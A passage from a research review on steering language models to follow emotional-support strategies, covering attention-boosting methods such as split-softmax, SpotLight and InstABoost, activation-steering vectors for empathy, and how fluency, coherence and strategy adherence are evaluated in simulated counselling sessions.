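Even a corrected SRA would measure only how much attention the model gives the strategy tokens. A head multiplies each attention weight by a *value*, a list of numbers calculated from the token, and adds up the results. A large weight on a token whose value contributes little therefore has little effect on the reply. Averaging over 1,024 heads also hides any small group of heads that produces most of the strategy's effect. Researchers have long debated whether attention weights explain what a model does, and these two objections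 from that debate apply to SRA.

Some recent evidence shows that the text a model attends to most is not always the text that changes its behaviour. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of intervention placed in a model's context. The one that received the most attention had no effect on the abandonment rate, the behaviour being studied. The only one that worked ranked third for attention. The comparison used 36 matched cases and attention from a single layer, and the interventions also differed in wording.

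The paper concludes that the amount of attention is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the effect. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, but the claim that it is not necessary is less so, because the intervention that worked still received a good deal of attention. An instruction that receives very little attention might well fail.

SRA also has the practical drawback of requiring access to the model's internal weights, which commercial chat services generally do not provide. It can be calculated only after the reply is finished, and by then a person or a classifier can read the reply itself.

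### Attention decay

Research on other kinds of instruction shows in more detail how attention changes during a conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024; a different group from the one behind ESCA) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system message, such as "Always reply in French." The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the other copy's message with a test question and generated a new answer. A short program scored how well that answer followed the system message.

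Across 200 conversations with Llama-2-70B, adherence fell substantially within the eight rounds. The tested copy also gradually took on its partner's instruction, which it never saw and could only have picked up from the partner's messages. This fits the previous section's suggestion that chatbots drift partly by imitating earlier turns, although here the model imitated its partner's turns rather than its own.

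To look for a cause, Li and colleagues added up the attention to the system message in one head of the smaller Llama-2-7B. In their 12 test conversations, the system message's share of attention stayed nearly level within each reply and dropped sharply between replies, a pattern they call *attention decay*. The growing number of tokens does not fully explain this pattern, because evenly spread attention would make the share shrink with every new token. For a 100-token system message, it would fall from 20% to 14% during a reply that began at token 500 and ran for 200 tokens.

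Their mathematical explanation uses a simplified model in which the chatbot's own tokens stay in roughly the same region of its internal space as the system message, while the user's tokens can lie far outside it. Each new user message therefore widens the region the conversation covers, and the system message accounts for a smaller part of it.

None of this proves that attention decay causes drift. The published plot covers one attention head from a smaller model than the one used in the drift experiment. Li and colleagues say that decay and drift occur together and call the causal link a hypothesis.

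### Split-softmax and its cost

If too little attention causes drift, forcing the attention back up should reduce it. Li and colleagues tested this with a method they call *split-softmax*, after the softmax function that turns a head's raw scores into weights. It requires no training and works as follows:

1. The model calculates its ordinary attention weights, which add up to one.
2. The method adds up the weights on the system message. This share is π.
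3. It replaces π with a larger share, πᵏ, where *k* is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses.
4. It multiplies every weight on the system message by πᵏ/π, and every other weight by (1 − πᵏ)/(1 − π). The weights still add up to one.
5. The model continues with the new weights.

If the system message gets 4% of the attention and *k* is 0.5, its share rises to 20%. Each of its weights becomes five times as large, and every other weight shrinks by a sixth. A *k* of 1 changes nothing, and smaller values give a stronger boost.

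Boosting one part of the prompt takes attention from everything else, including the user's question. Li and colleagues measured the effect on performance by asking questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, partway through the conversation. Stronger boosting kept the chatbot closer to its system message but lowered its MMLU score.

They compared split-softmax with two other methods. One repeats the system message before the user's turns. The other, *classifier-free guidance*, runs the model with and without the system message and exaggerates the difference. Like split-softmax, both reduced the model's accuracy more when applied more strongly. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax kept the model following its instructions at least as consistently as either alternative. However, repetition worked better late in the conversation, and it doesn't require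 access to the model's internals. The comparison used only five system messages, so small differences between the methods may not be reliable.

### Stronger tests of cause

Later work applied the same idea to more models and tasks. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) boosts attention to the instruction only when its share falls below a 10% target. *InstABoost*, introduced in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025), adds a constant to the raw attention score of every instruction token. This multiplies the token's weight by a fixed factor before the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

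The methods behave differently when the instruction already gets plenty of attention. The 10% target in the table comes from the SpotLight experiments, and the other settings are illustrative.

| Method | Share after the boost, starting from 4% | Share after the boost, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Split-softmax, *k* = 0.5 | 20% | 50% |
| SpotLight, 10% target | 9% | 25% |
| InstABoost, fivefold boost | 17% | 63% |

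SpotLight improved adherence on all seven models tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, followed every instruction in 54% of prompts, up from 45%. These were simple instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words.

The multi-turn test is closer to a support conversation. Each of its 300 conversations had five user turns and five instructions, and the model's earlier replies stayed in the prompt. Over the conversation, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without SpotLight and 9.3% with it. The prompts and models were the same in both cases, so the extra attention must have caused the smaller drop.

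InstABoost matched or outperformed the alternatives across 15 tasks, including expressing an emotion, adopting a persona and answering truthfully. Guardieiro and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the instruction and the rest of the prompt supply competing rules. Boosting the instruction makes it harder for the other rules to override it. Their mathematics also predicts that too strong a boost will suppress details the language model needs to give a relevant answer.

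Experiments have shown this danger. Venkateswaran and Contractor show that an extreme target makes the output incoherent, though they report no general loss of ability at a target of 10%. Guardieiro and colleagues tested SpotLight on their own tasks and found that its replies became less relevant. This matters for a support chatbot, because a reply that follows the strategy perfectly is still poor if it misses what the seeker just said.

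These experiments are evidence that attention affects how well models follow instructions, but they do not show that SRA is a good measure of adherence. Forcing attention up may improve adherence even if natural differences in attention did not cause the differences between prompt layouts. A direct test would apply SpotLight to the strategy tokens in the standard layout. Adherence should rise to about the level of 1-before if attention explains the advantage of 1-before, but much of the gap should remain if imitation explains it.

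SpotLight improved adherence to instructions about format and, to some extent, topic and style, but not to instructions to be helpful or supportive. Venkateswaran and Contractor suggest that following the latter may depend more on the model's abilities than on how much attention the instruction gets. The benefit might therefore vary a good deal across the 15-strategy list, since "ask a question" is closer to a format, while "reframe negative thoughts" calls for more judgement.

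### How activation steering works

Activation steering guides a model by changing its activations instead of giving it an instruction. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the token's *activation*. Researchers have found that some qualities of text, such as sentiment, correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. Moving the activations along that direction while the model writes strengthens or weakens that quality.

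To find a direction, researchers usually collect examples that have the quality and examples that lack it. They run both sets through the model and subtract the average activations:

*v* = mean(*h* with the quality) − mean(*h* without it).

During generation, they add a multiple of this vector at one or more layers:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

Suppose activations had only three numbers. If replies that ask questions average (2, 1, 0) and other replies average (1, 1, 1), the vector is the difference, (1, 0, −1). A strength α of 2 adds 2 to the first number and subtracts 2 from the third. A negative α makes questions less likely.

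Researchers have to find both the layer and the strength by trial and error. Strengths are not comparable between studies, because the effect also depends on the length of the vector and on how many layers receive it.

### Separate vectors for parts of empathy

The closest approach to steering a named strategy comes from Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*. They used an existing scheme called EPITOME, which scores replies from 0 to 2 on three components:

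- *Emotional reactions* express warmth, compassion or concern.
- *Interpretations* show an understanding of the seeker's feelings and situation.
- *Explorations* ask about them.

These components resemble reassurance, reflection and questions in ESConv. For each one, Ha and colleagues built a vector from 100 peer-support replies that had it and 100 that lacked it. They tested the vectors on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 200 posts from people seeking support. Steering worked most reliably at layer 15 and could fail badly at the last layer. When they added the emotional-reactions vector at Mistral's last layer, the score it was meant to raise fell from 1.03 to 0.01.

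GPT-5-mini, used as a judge, and a classifier trained on EPITOME scored the replies. The table shows how much each vector changed its own component at layer 15, with a strength of 2.

| Vector | Change according to the classifier | Change according to the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | +0.07 to +0.24 | +0.18 to +0.32 |
| Explorations | +0.35 to +0.93 | +0.19 to +0.33 |
| Interpretations | +0.47 to +1.36 | −0.01 to +0.15 |

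Both the classifier and the judge scored the steered replies higher on emotional reactions and exploration. For interpretations, the large gain appears almost only in the classifier's scores. The judge had already scored the unsteered replies at 1.75 or more out of 2, which left little room to improve. But the published example also casts doubt on the classifier. In it, a poster describes lying on the grass and recommends enjoying nature. The steered reply agrees and adds general remarks such as "there is beauty in simplicity." The classifier's interpretation score rose from 0 to 2 with steering, though the steered reply says almost nothing about the poster's experience.

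The components also interfered with one another. At a strength of 1, the exploration vector raised Llama's exploration score by 0.57 but lowered emotional reactions by 0.23. This may be partly because asking a question leaves less room in the reply for sympathy. The example replies used to build the vectors also contributed. When Ha and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from examples balanced on the other two components, the unwanted fall in emotional reactions shrank from 0.12 to 0.05, so better examples could make the control more selective.

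No people rated the steered replies, so Ha and colleagues rightly describe the exploration result as control over a classifier's score, not as evidence of deeper exploration.

Steering did modest damage to Llama's general ability to predict text, as measured by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 8 means that the model predicts each token about as well as if it were guessing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. On passages from Wikipedia, Llama's perplexity was 8.04 without steering. With the exploration vector, it rose to 8.40 at a strength of 1 and 10.13 at a strength of 2. The other two vectors raised it less. These figures do not measure how fluent the replies were.

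### Steering towards emotional support

Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, measured fluency on the model's own output and found a much larger loss. Their system, STAR, first looks for the layer where steering should have the most influence. To find it, they had ChatGPT write short dialogues. In one, Person A says that floods destroyed entire villages and Person B begins, "That's", which a sensitive speaker might complete with "devastating". They then estimated how much each layer's activations shifted the model between a fitting word and an insensitive one. For emotional support, layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B had the most influence.

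The vector came from at least 11 supportive texts and as many dismissive ones, most of them written by GPT-4. STAR adds it only at the last 15 token positions. Chebrolu and colleagues chose the strength by trying eight settings on 100 text-message conversations and scoring how positive the replies sounded and how predictable their wording was.

| Strength | Positive sentiment (0 to 1) | Perplexity of the replies |
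|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 20 |
| 2.0 (chosen) | 0.92 | 55 |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 90 |
| 4.0 | Below 0.96 | 450 |

The chosen setting tripled perplexity. The researchers call this increase moderate, which seems to understate it. But three human annotators rated the steered replies more natural than the unsteered ones, at 3.50 against 2.38 out of 5. Their overall ratings were 3.53 with STAR, 2.54 without steering and 2.76 when the same vector was added at every layer and position. Higher perplexity can mean unusual wording as well as broken wording, and the unsteered replies were evidently not very good. Each condition had only 10 to 46 rated replies, so the averages are imprecise.

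In an earlier paper on the same approach, published in *Conversations*, Chebrolu, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) say that steering worked without loss of fluency, but the main text gives results for sentiment and word use and no direct measure of fluency. The gains were also tiny, with the average score for words associated with joy rising from 0.125 to 0.135 in the support task.

Sentiment is a poor measure of support, because a reflective statement about grief should not sound positive. In some of STAR's failures, the vector added warmth regardless of the conversation. After a person answered a casual question about who they were going sledding with, the steered model replied, "You have grown up into such an amazing person." Other steered replies repeated the model's previous message word for word or invented an unrelated story.

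Chebrolu and colleagues rightly conclude from these cases that a fixed vector pushes towards a behaviour whether or not it suits the moment. The vector may improve adherence, but it cannot adjust for appropriateness.

### Steering switched on and off between turns

STAR also comes closest to turn-by-turn control. In conversations where the steered model replied twice, Chebrolu and colleagues steered both replies, only the first, only the second, or neither. Overall human ratings ranged from 3.08 when neither reply was steered to 3.44 when both were, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

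The researchers also report that the effects of steering grow over several turns, but the automatic scores do not support this. The share of positive replies rose from 0.33 with a prompt-only baseline to about 0.78 when both replies were steered, and it rose by about the same amount when neither was. Expressions of gratitude show the same pattern. Something other than the vector must therefore account for most of the change.

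### Can people tell?

The largest human evaluation of activation steering in this area tested emotional tone. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a version of Llama 3 towards anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise at eight strengths, including zero. In total, 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings of how intense the emotion was and how easy the text was to understand.

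Steering at a moderate strength of about 0.15 made the target emotion noticeably stronger while keeping the text comprehensible. The effect varied widely between emotions. Steering strength accounted for 62% of the otherwise unexplained variation in ratings of disgust and 54% for fear, but only 4% for surprise. Automatic scores of text quality had an average correlation of 0.78 with human scores, but the correlation for individual comparisons ranged from 0.16 to 0.99. A developer could use automatic scoring to rule out clearly excessive strengths, but would still need people to check the final setting.

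Diallo and colleagues define style as how something is said, regardless of its content, but most support strategies also affect content. "I'm sorry, have you tried talking to your manager?" and "Have you tried talking to your manager?" differ in style, because the first is warmer, but both use the same strategy, which is to make a suggestion.

### From tone to a planned strategy

None of these studies steers a model through named strategies turn by turn. Ha and colleagues have vectors for three components that resemble strategies, but they apply one vector to a single reply. Chebrolu and colleagues switch steering on and off between turns, but they use one vector for support in general. A study could combine the two approaches by building a vector for every strategy, adding the one the plan called for at each turn, and asking people who did not know which strategy was assigned to name the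 strategy in the reply.

The 15-strategy list would make this difficult. Vectors for neighbouring strategies such as "stress management" and "suggest options" would probably point in similar directions because the replies are so alike. "Collaborative planning" depends on what the seeker has already proposed, which a fixed vector does not contain. The contrasting examples for "avoid judgment and criticism" would have to be judgmental replies, and the resulting vector might simply make the chatbot kinder, whatever strategy it was using.

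## Whether steered replies stay fluent and coherent

A reply can carry out its strategy and still be poor conversation, and each way of steering can cause this differently. A badly timed instruction can make the reply less relevant to what the seeker just said. Training on synthetic replies can fill the chatbot's replies with stock phrases. Activation steering can make the wording less fluent, as the rise in perplexity suggested.

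### Three qualities that can come apart

Researchers use the word "fluency" in different ways. *OpeNLGauge* (2025), an automatic method for scoring generated text, counts text as fluent if it is grammatical, natural and easy to understand. The instructions for human raters in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) are narrower. There, text is fluent if it is grammatical, however simple, and coherent if it keeps to a consistent thread. The narrower definition is more useful here because it keeps three faults apart:

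- *Fluency* means that the reply is free of language mistakes that a person would not typically make.
- *Coherence* means that the reply makes sense as a whole and follows from the conversation so far.
- *Naturalness* means that the reply sounds like something a person would say in that setting.

Suppose a seeker writes, "My manager gave me two more projects today and I can't keep up," and the assigned strategy is "suggest options". All three invented replies below follow the strategy.

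| Reply | Fluent? | Coherent? | Natural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One option might be ask your manager for moving the deadlines." | No | Yes | No |
| "Maybe you could tell your manager you've got time to spare." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "One available option is the initiation of a dialogue with management concerning workload allocation." | Yes | Yes | No |

Current models rarely make the grammatical mistakes in the first row. The other two faults are more likely, and a strategy classifier would miss both.

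### Fine-tuned models against their base models

To check that their fine-tuned models had not become less coherent, natural or consistent, Madani and colleagues generated about 500 pairs of replies for each model under random strategies. Each pair had one reply from the base model and one from its fine-tuned version, both with the standard prompt, and GPT-4o chose the better one. Because a model judge can favour a reply for its position, they ran every comparison twice with the order swapped and recorded a tie when the two verdicts conflicted.

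| Model | Fine-tuned version won | Tie | Base model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 74.12% | 18.63% | 7.25% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.78% | 35.29% | 13.92% |

In the human comparison of 150 pairs described earlier, the fine-tuned Llama 2 won 79.41% of its comparisons, which is consistent with 54 wins in 68 pairs.

Madani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved adherence to the strategy while preserving coherence and quality. Neither the GPT-4o comparison nor the human one can establish that coherence and quality were preserved, because each combined them with adherence in a single judgment. GPT-4o was told to consider adherence "most importantly", and only then quality, naturalness, consistency and coherence. The human raters gave one number to show which reply best followed the strategy while staying consistent, coherent and natural.

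Adherence alone could explain most of the Llama 2 result. According to the strategy classifier, the fine-tuned model followed its strategy in 93.3% of replies and the base model in 14.4%. Imagine a judge that ignored quality altogether, preferred whichever reply followed the strategy, and called a tie if both or neither did. If the two models' failures were independent, the fine-tuned model would win

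0.933 × (1 − 0.144) ≈ 80%

of comparisons, lose 1% and tie 19%. The real figures were 74%, 7% and 19%. A modest loss of coherence could easily be hidden in such a result.

For Llama 3, the same calculation predicts 38% wins, 4% losses and 58% ties. GPT-4o picked a winner far more often, with about 13 points more wins and 10 points more losses than predicted. This fairly even split hints that neither model wrote clearly better when both replies followed the strategy. The estimate is rough, since the classifier probably overrates the fine-tuned model and GPT-4o may have favored replies that followed the strategy more closely.

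With separate scores, the researchers could have compared coherence only in the pairs where both replies followed the strategy. They could also have checked whether coherence dropped mainly when the random strategy was awkward, such as chit chat after a painful story, in which case the cause would be the instruction rather than the training. Scoring each reply by itself would also have identified pairs in which both replies were poor, which a preference between them cannot show.

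### A reply built from its own instructions

The fine-tuned Llama 3 lost on the collaborative planning example quoted earlier. In that example, the supporter has suggested that an employer might take a chance on someone from another field, and the seeker agrees to try. The table compares the model's reply with the example sentences from the strategy definition in its prompt.

| Wording in the definition | Wording in the reply |
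|---|---|
| "work together to come up with a plan that feels comfortable for you" | The same 13 words |
| "some steps you can take to approach this problem" | "some steps you can take to approach this challenge" |
| "brainstorm some strategies that could help you manage this stress" | "brainstorm some strategies that could help you manage this situation" |

Thirty of the reply's 44 words come from these three runs. The reply opens by praising the idea the seeker has just accepted, but it does not name the idea or mention the job search, so it would fit almost any conversation in which someone agrees to try something. The base model also borrowed the phrase about brainstorming strategies, but applied it to making the seeker's application stand out.

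GPT-4o, the judge, preferred the base model's reply because it "flows better and feels more personalized". Madani and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned model's loss in this example to a lack of natural flow. However, the judge also rated the base model's plan as more concrete and listed this under adherence, so it is unclear, even from its full reasoning, which quality decided the result. The fine-tuned reply was also arguably the more collaborative of the two, since it asked the seeker what steps to take.

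Copied phrases probably also raise adherence scores. In the simple predictor described earlier, the five phrases that best indicated collaborative planning were "work together", "together come", "let work", "come plan" and "brainstorm strategies". After common words are removed, the fine-tuned reply contains all five, while the base model's reply contains only "brainstorm strategies". The strategy classifier may well rely on similar phrases.

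The judge can reward copying too. The fine-tuned model won the affirmation example quoted earlier, and GPT-4o cited its borrowed phrase "incredible strength and courage" as directly affirming the seeker's qualities. A developer who selects models by these scores could end up with a model that repeats wording from its instructions. Removing the example sentences from the definitions before generating training data, or writing new ones for each reply, might prevent the copying, but the researchers did not test either.

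### Formulaic replies that people like

A formulaic reply can still seem natural to readers. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, labelled the moves in 3,265 model replies and 1,290 human replies to people seeking support on Reddit, then looked for a sequence of moves that many replies shared.

The models typically began by paraphrasing the person's situation and validating their feelings, sometimes after a line such as "I'm so sorry to hear that." They then gave advice and information, mixed with encouragement or more validation. In the sample used to find this template, it matched 83% to 90% of each model's replies and 40% of replies by people with a background in psychology. In a second sample, it matched 60% to 83% of replies from newer models and only 6% of popular Reddit comments.

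Readers still preferred the models. In the first sample, the three models had average empathy ratings between 4.14 and 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the people.

The template is looser than these percentages may suggest, because it allows moves to repeat and swap places. It also has no place for self-disclosure, which appeared in 68% of the Reddit comments, so a comment that opened with the commenter's own story could not match it, even if the rest was predictable. Still, the main finding matters for anyone testing a support chatbot, because someone who rates a single reply cannot tell that the next fifty have the same structure, which a regular user might well notice.

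The models in this study had no assigned strategy and wrote long replies with several moves. Assigning one strategy per turn would break up this template but could replace it with 15 shorter ones.

Measuring how much a reply depends on the message before it can help detect such formulas. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) describes a counselling system in which one model selects a strategy and another, trained to follow it, writes the reply. Its measure of responsiveness builds on *mutual information*, which is how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose clients send one of two messages equally often. The mutual information is 1 bit if each message always gets its own reply, because the reply then reveals which message came before it, and 0 if both get "let's work together to come up with a plan". But a high value does not guarantee coherence, since a chatbot that merely repeated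 the client's words would also score well.

Simpler measures, such as Distinct-2, track how varied the wording is. Wang and colleagues used Distinct-2 to calculate the share of two-word sequences in a model's output that are different from one another. Giving models a cognitive behavioural therapy strategy hardly changed the score, which went from 12.5 to 12.9 for GPT-4o and from 12.3 to 12.2 for Llama 4 Maverick. The largest change was a rise from 13.6 to 14.9 for DeepSeek-V3. So strategies did not make the wording noticeably more repetitive overall. But Distinct-2 can miss a repeated formula when its details change, such as "It sounds like you're feeling" followed by a new emotion each time.

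### Where experts and lay readers disagree

*Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2024), an older study, shows how much judgments of steered replies can depend on who is judging. Models continued counselling conversations under two prompts. With the standard prompt, the model just wrote the therapist's next turn. With the strategy prompt, it first predicted a strategy from the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code, such as an affirmation or a closed question, and then wrote a reply that followed it.

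Six experts in motivational interviewing assessed replies to 100 conversations and rated the strategy-based replies significantly higher than the standard ones for fitting both the conversation and the principles of the method. They also found that the strategy guided the strategy-based replies more effectively, as expected, because the standard replies were written without it.

Another 55 people without this expertise rated replies from GPT-4 and from Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. The table gives their average scores on two collections of conversations, AnnoMI and BiMISC.

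| Reply from | AnnoMI: coherence | AnnoMI: empathy | BiMISC: coherence | BiMISC: empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human therapist | 2.93 | 2.92 | 2.65 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4, standard | 3.88 | 3.94 | 3.94 | 3.99 |
| GPT-4, with strategy | 3.72 | 3.68 | 3.79 | 3.87 |
| Vicuna, standard | 3.69 | 3.70 | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| Vicuna, with strategy | 3.75 | 3.77 | 3.79 | 3.85 |

Laypeople rated GPT-4's replies lower when it followed the strategies and Vicuna's higher. For GPT-4, only the drop in empathy was statistically significant, so there is no firm evidence that its replies became less coherent. Sun and colleagues report significant gains for Vicuna on both collections, which is surprising for AnnoMI, where the gains were at most 0.07 points.

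Part of GPT-4's loss may be due to its shorter replies. In the automatic tests, its replies to AnnoMI conversations fell from an average of 54 words to 23 when it was given a strategy, and a short reply has less room for warmth. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Vicuna's replies also became shorter.

In one example that helps explain the disagreement, a client who has cut down to about five cigarettes a day says it is going well. GPT-4's standard reply praises the client for finding a rhythm and recommends carrying on with whatever works. The strategy-based reply calls the client's approach commendable, then asks how they feel about their smoking and whether they would like to change anything. Lay readers gave the standard reply 5 for empathy and the strategy-based one 4. The experts preferred the strategy-based reply, by 5 to 3.

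The experts' view is reasonable, because the standard reply gives the client little chance to find their own reasons to change. But someone reading a single exchange sees praise in the standard reply and a probing question in the strategy-based one. The strategy-based reply also did not fully follow its assigned strategy, which included a closed question (one with a short, fixed answer). It asked "How do you feel about your current smoking pattern", which is an open question.

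Lay ratings are an unreliable guide to professional quality, since these readers scored the human therapists lowest. The therapist's turn in the published example reads like transcribed speech, with false starts that look clumsy in writing. Readers may have rewarded polished writing as much as good counselling.

### Scoring behaviour and coherence separately

A small benchmark from early 2025 compared ordinary prompting with *feature steering*, a form of activation steering that strengthens or weakens directions inside the model that researchers have linked to particular concepts. It tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on ten goals, such as "be professional" and "be creative", with 30 prompts for each goal. GPT-4o-mini gave every output two scores from 1 to 5, one for the requested behaviour and one for coherence.

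Adding the goal to the prompt produced the behaviour at least as well as feature steering in most cases, and left coherence at its normal level. Automatic feature steering lowered coherence by about 0.6 points. Using both together produced the strongest behaviour but still lowered coherence. A single combined score could have made the joint method look best and hidden this loss of coherence.

A model steered towards creativity lost both fluency and coherence when it wrote a story about a magical forest that mostly repeated the word "ideas". Other outputs lost only coherence, staying grammatical but drifting off topic. The coherence score combined logic with fluency, so it could not separate these cases. The test used single prompts about general styles, so its figures may not carry over to support conversations.

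Among studies of emotional support, *Chain-of-Conceptual-Thought Elicits Daily Conversation in Large Language Models* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring fluency by itself. In its method, a model writes a tag naming an emotion, strategy or topic, then writes text meant to fit the tag. Four annotators scored fluency separately from qualities such as sensitivity and effectiveness, and generally rated the tagged replies above those from ordinary prompting. The study did not measure whether the text matched its tag. Its GPT-4o comparison reused Madani and colleagues' judge prompt, so it has the same problem of a combined verdict.

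Strategies may even improve coherence when they suit the conversation. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a client has already described a negative thought, the feelings it causes and how they behave as a result. Without a strategy, the model asks for the same information again. With a strategy called "modeling", it summarises how the client's events, thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another. The second reply is more coherent because it builds on what the client has already said. In this study a model chose the strategy to fit the conversation, whereas Madani and colleagues assigned theirs at random, so the two studies could easily reach opposite results about coherence.

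Restricting each reply to one strategy may also lower the quality of the conversation. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) compared a system limited to one strategy per turn with two that could combine several. GPT-5 played the seekers, and three professional annotators ranked the conversations from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). The single-strategy system came last overall, with an average rank of 2.34. The systems that combined strategies also benefited from added reasoning and reinforcement learning, so the restriction probably accounts for only part of the difference. The annotators judged how well each system identified the problem, comforted the seeker and made suggestions, but did not rate fluency or naturalness separately.

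Some developers now train for warmth as a separate step. *PSY-STEP* (2026) describes a counselling model that first learns to follow planned sequences of actions, then trains further on preferred replies to become more empathetic while still following the plan. Such training needs separate scores for empathy and plan-following even more than an evaluation does, because a combined score could reward the model for improving at one while getting worse at the other.

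### Differences that favourable ratings miss

Overall ratings can also miss changes in what a reply does. *What Users Cannot See* tested this with GPT-5.6 on about 3,000 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. For each post, the model wrote one reply without special instructions, one as a close friend and one as a licensed therapist. Two other models scored how much each reply soothed the person, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the person's account of events.

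Both roles made the replies more soothing, but they had opposite effects on reframing and endorsement. The therapist role increased reframing by 0.22 standard deviations and reduced endorsement by 0.10. The friend role increased endorsement by 0.21 and reduced reframing by 0.08. If someone is convinced that a colleague is out to get them, a friend-like reply might confirm the suspicion as kindly as a therapist-like reply would question it.

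In a separate test, 94 adults each read one post and its three replies. They rated the replies almost equally helpful on a scale from 0 to 4, with averages of 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. They identified the role correctly 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so they did notice some difference between the replies.

The study steered the model with a role rather than a named strategy, but the same problem could affect strategies. If a model instructed to reframe a negative thought agreed with the thought instead, readers might still find the reply fluent, coherent and helpful.

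The similar ratings do not prove that readers cannot notice such differences, though. Friend replies treated the user's assumptions as fact only 13 percentage points more often than therapist replies, so many pairs may have differed little. The researchers also counted average ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a point, a wide margin on a five-point scale. A stronger test would use only pairs in which one reply clearly endorses the user's account and the other clearly questions it.

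## Following a planned sequence through simulated sessions

Chatbots have to follow a plan for a whole session, but they follow even a single strategy less closely as conversations get longer. Testing a plan requires complete sessions, in which the seeker's next message depends on what the chatbot just did.

Simulated clients are language models that play the person seeking support. They let researchers run hundreds of sessions at low cost, give every chatbot the same clients, and test plans that might harm someone in distress. But the results depend on how realistic the simulated clients are, and language models tend to be easier to help than people are.

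### A first therapy session in eleven stages

Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSAGE*, planned a complete first session of cognitive behavioural therapy. Their team is not the one that built IntentionESC. Following a standard textbook, they divided the session into eleven stages:

1. Greet the client.
2. Set an agenda.
3. Check the client's mood.
4. Ask what has happened recently.
5. Discuss the diagnosis.
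6. Identify problems and goals.
7. Explain the cognitive model, in which thoughts lead to emotions and emotions to behaviour.
8. Apply the model to one of the client's problems.
9. Ask the client for a summary.
10. Agree on homework.
11. Ask for feedback.

A *controller* tracks the stage and decides when to move to the next one. Within a stage, a *policy*, here a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, picks one of seven therapist intentions for the next message: support, encouraging emotional expression, clarifying, focusing, identifying feelings, identifying maladaptive cognitions (unhelpful thoughts) and normalising the client's experience. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then writes the message. The stages serve as the plan and the intentions as the strategies.

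### The mood check, step by step

Each stage has a written goal. In the mood check, the client should describe their mood and indicate that they have finished. After every client reply, the controller calculates a completion score between 0 and 1:

*G* = (*s* + *e*) / 2.

Here *s* is the similarity in meaning between the reply and the goal. The controller counts raw similarities of 0.3 or less as 0 and those of 0.7 or more as 1, and rescales the values in between. The other term, *e*, is a separate language model's estimate of the probability that the reply *entails* the goal, meaning that the goal follows from what the client said. The session moves on when *G* reaches 0.8.

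Entailment matters because a reply can be on the right subject without meeting the goal. Zhang and colleagues give the example "I don't know how I feel." The other two replies and the numbers below are invented.

| Client's reply | Raw similarity | *s* | *e* | *G* | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know how I feel." | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Stay |
| "Maybe a 4 out of 10." | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | Stay |
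| "My mood is low, about a 4, and that's really all." | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Move on |

When the score falls short, the system tries again:

1. The policy receives a numerical summary of the last few messages, the current stage and the number of turns spent in it.
2. It selects an intention, say identifying feelings.
3. The program writes a prompt containing the intention, the stage's goal, the recent conversation and an example such as "What word best describes how you feel right now?"
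4. GPT-4o-mini writes the counsellor's message, the client answers, and the controller scores the answer.

If the client has not met the goal after three turns, the controller moves on anyway. The limit is two turns for the greeting and ten for each of the five middle stages.

During training, the policy earned a reward for relevant messages and for getting the client to talk about themselves, which the program measured by counting first-person pronouns and mentions of personal matters such as family or work. It also received a small penalty for long stages. Part of the relevance score was the probability that the client's message entailed the counsellor's. This favoured repeating the client, because a question or a new idea does not follow logically from what the client said. The reward did not measure whether a message carried out its intention.

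### How much the plan and the policy helped

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of running the eleven stages, with simulated clients who had either an anxiety disorder or major depression. Stage success is the average completion score when each stage ended.

| Version | Anxiety: stage success | Anxiety: counsellor messages | Depression: stage success | Depression: counsellor messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
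| Whole protocol in one prompt | 0.48 | 50.0 | 0.38 | 50.0 |
| One stage at a time, no intentions | 0.78 | 64.5 | 0.77 | 66.0 |
| One stage at a time, random intentions | 0.77 | 50.9 | 0.77 | 51.2 |
| One stage at a time, learned policy | 0.85 | 46.1 | 0.84 | 47.6 |

Most of the apparent gain came from giving the model the stages one at a time. Choosing intentions at random gave almost the same stage success as letting the model choose its own approach, and took fewer messages. The learned policy added about 0.08 to stage success for anxiety and 0.07 for depression.

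While explaining the cognitive model to depressed clients, the policy used each of the seven intentions between 13.1% and 15.7% of the time, close to the 14.3% that equal use would give. It may still have chosen well based on what the client had just said, but it evidently did not learn to favor particular intentions at this stage.

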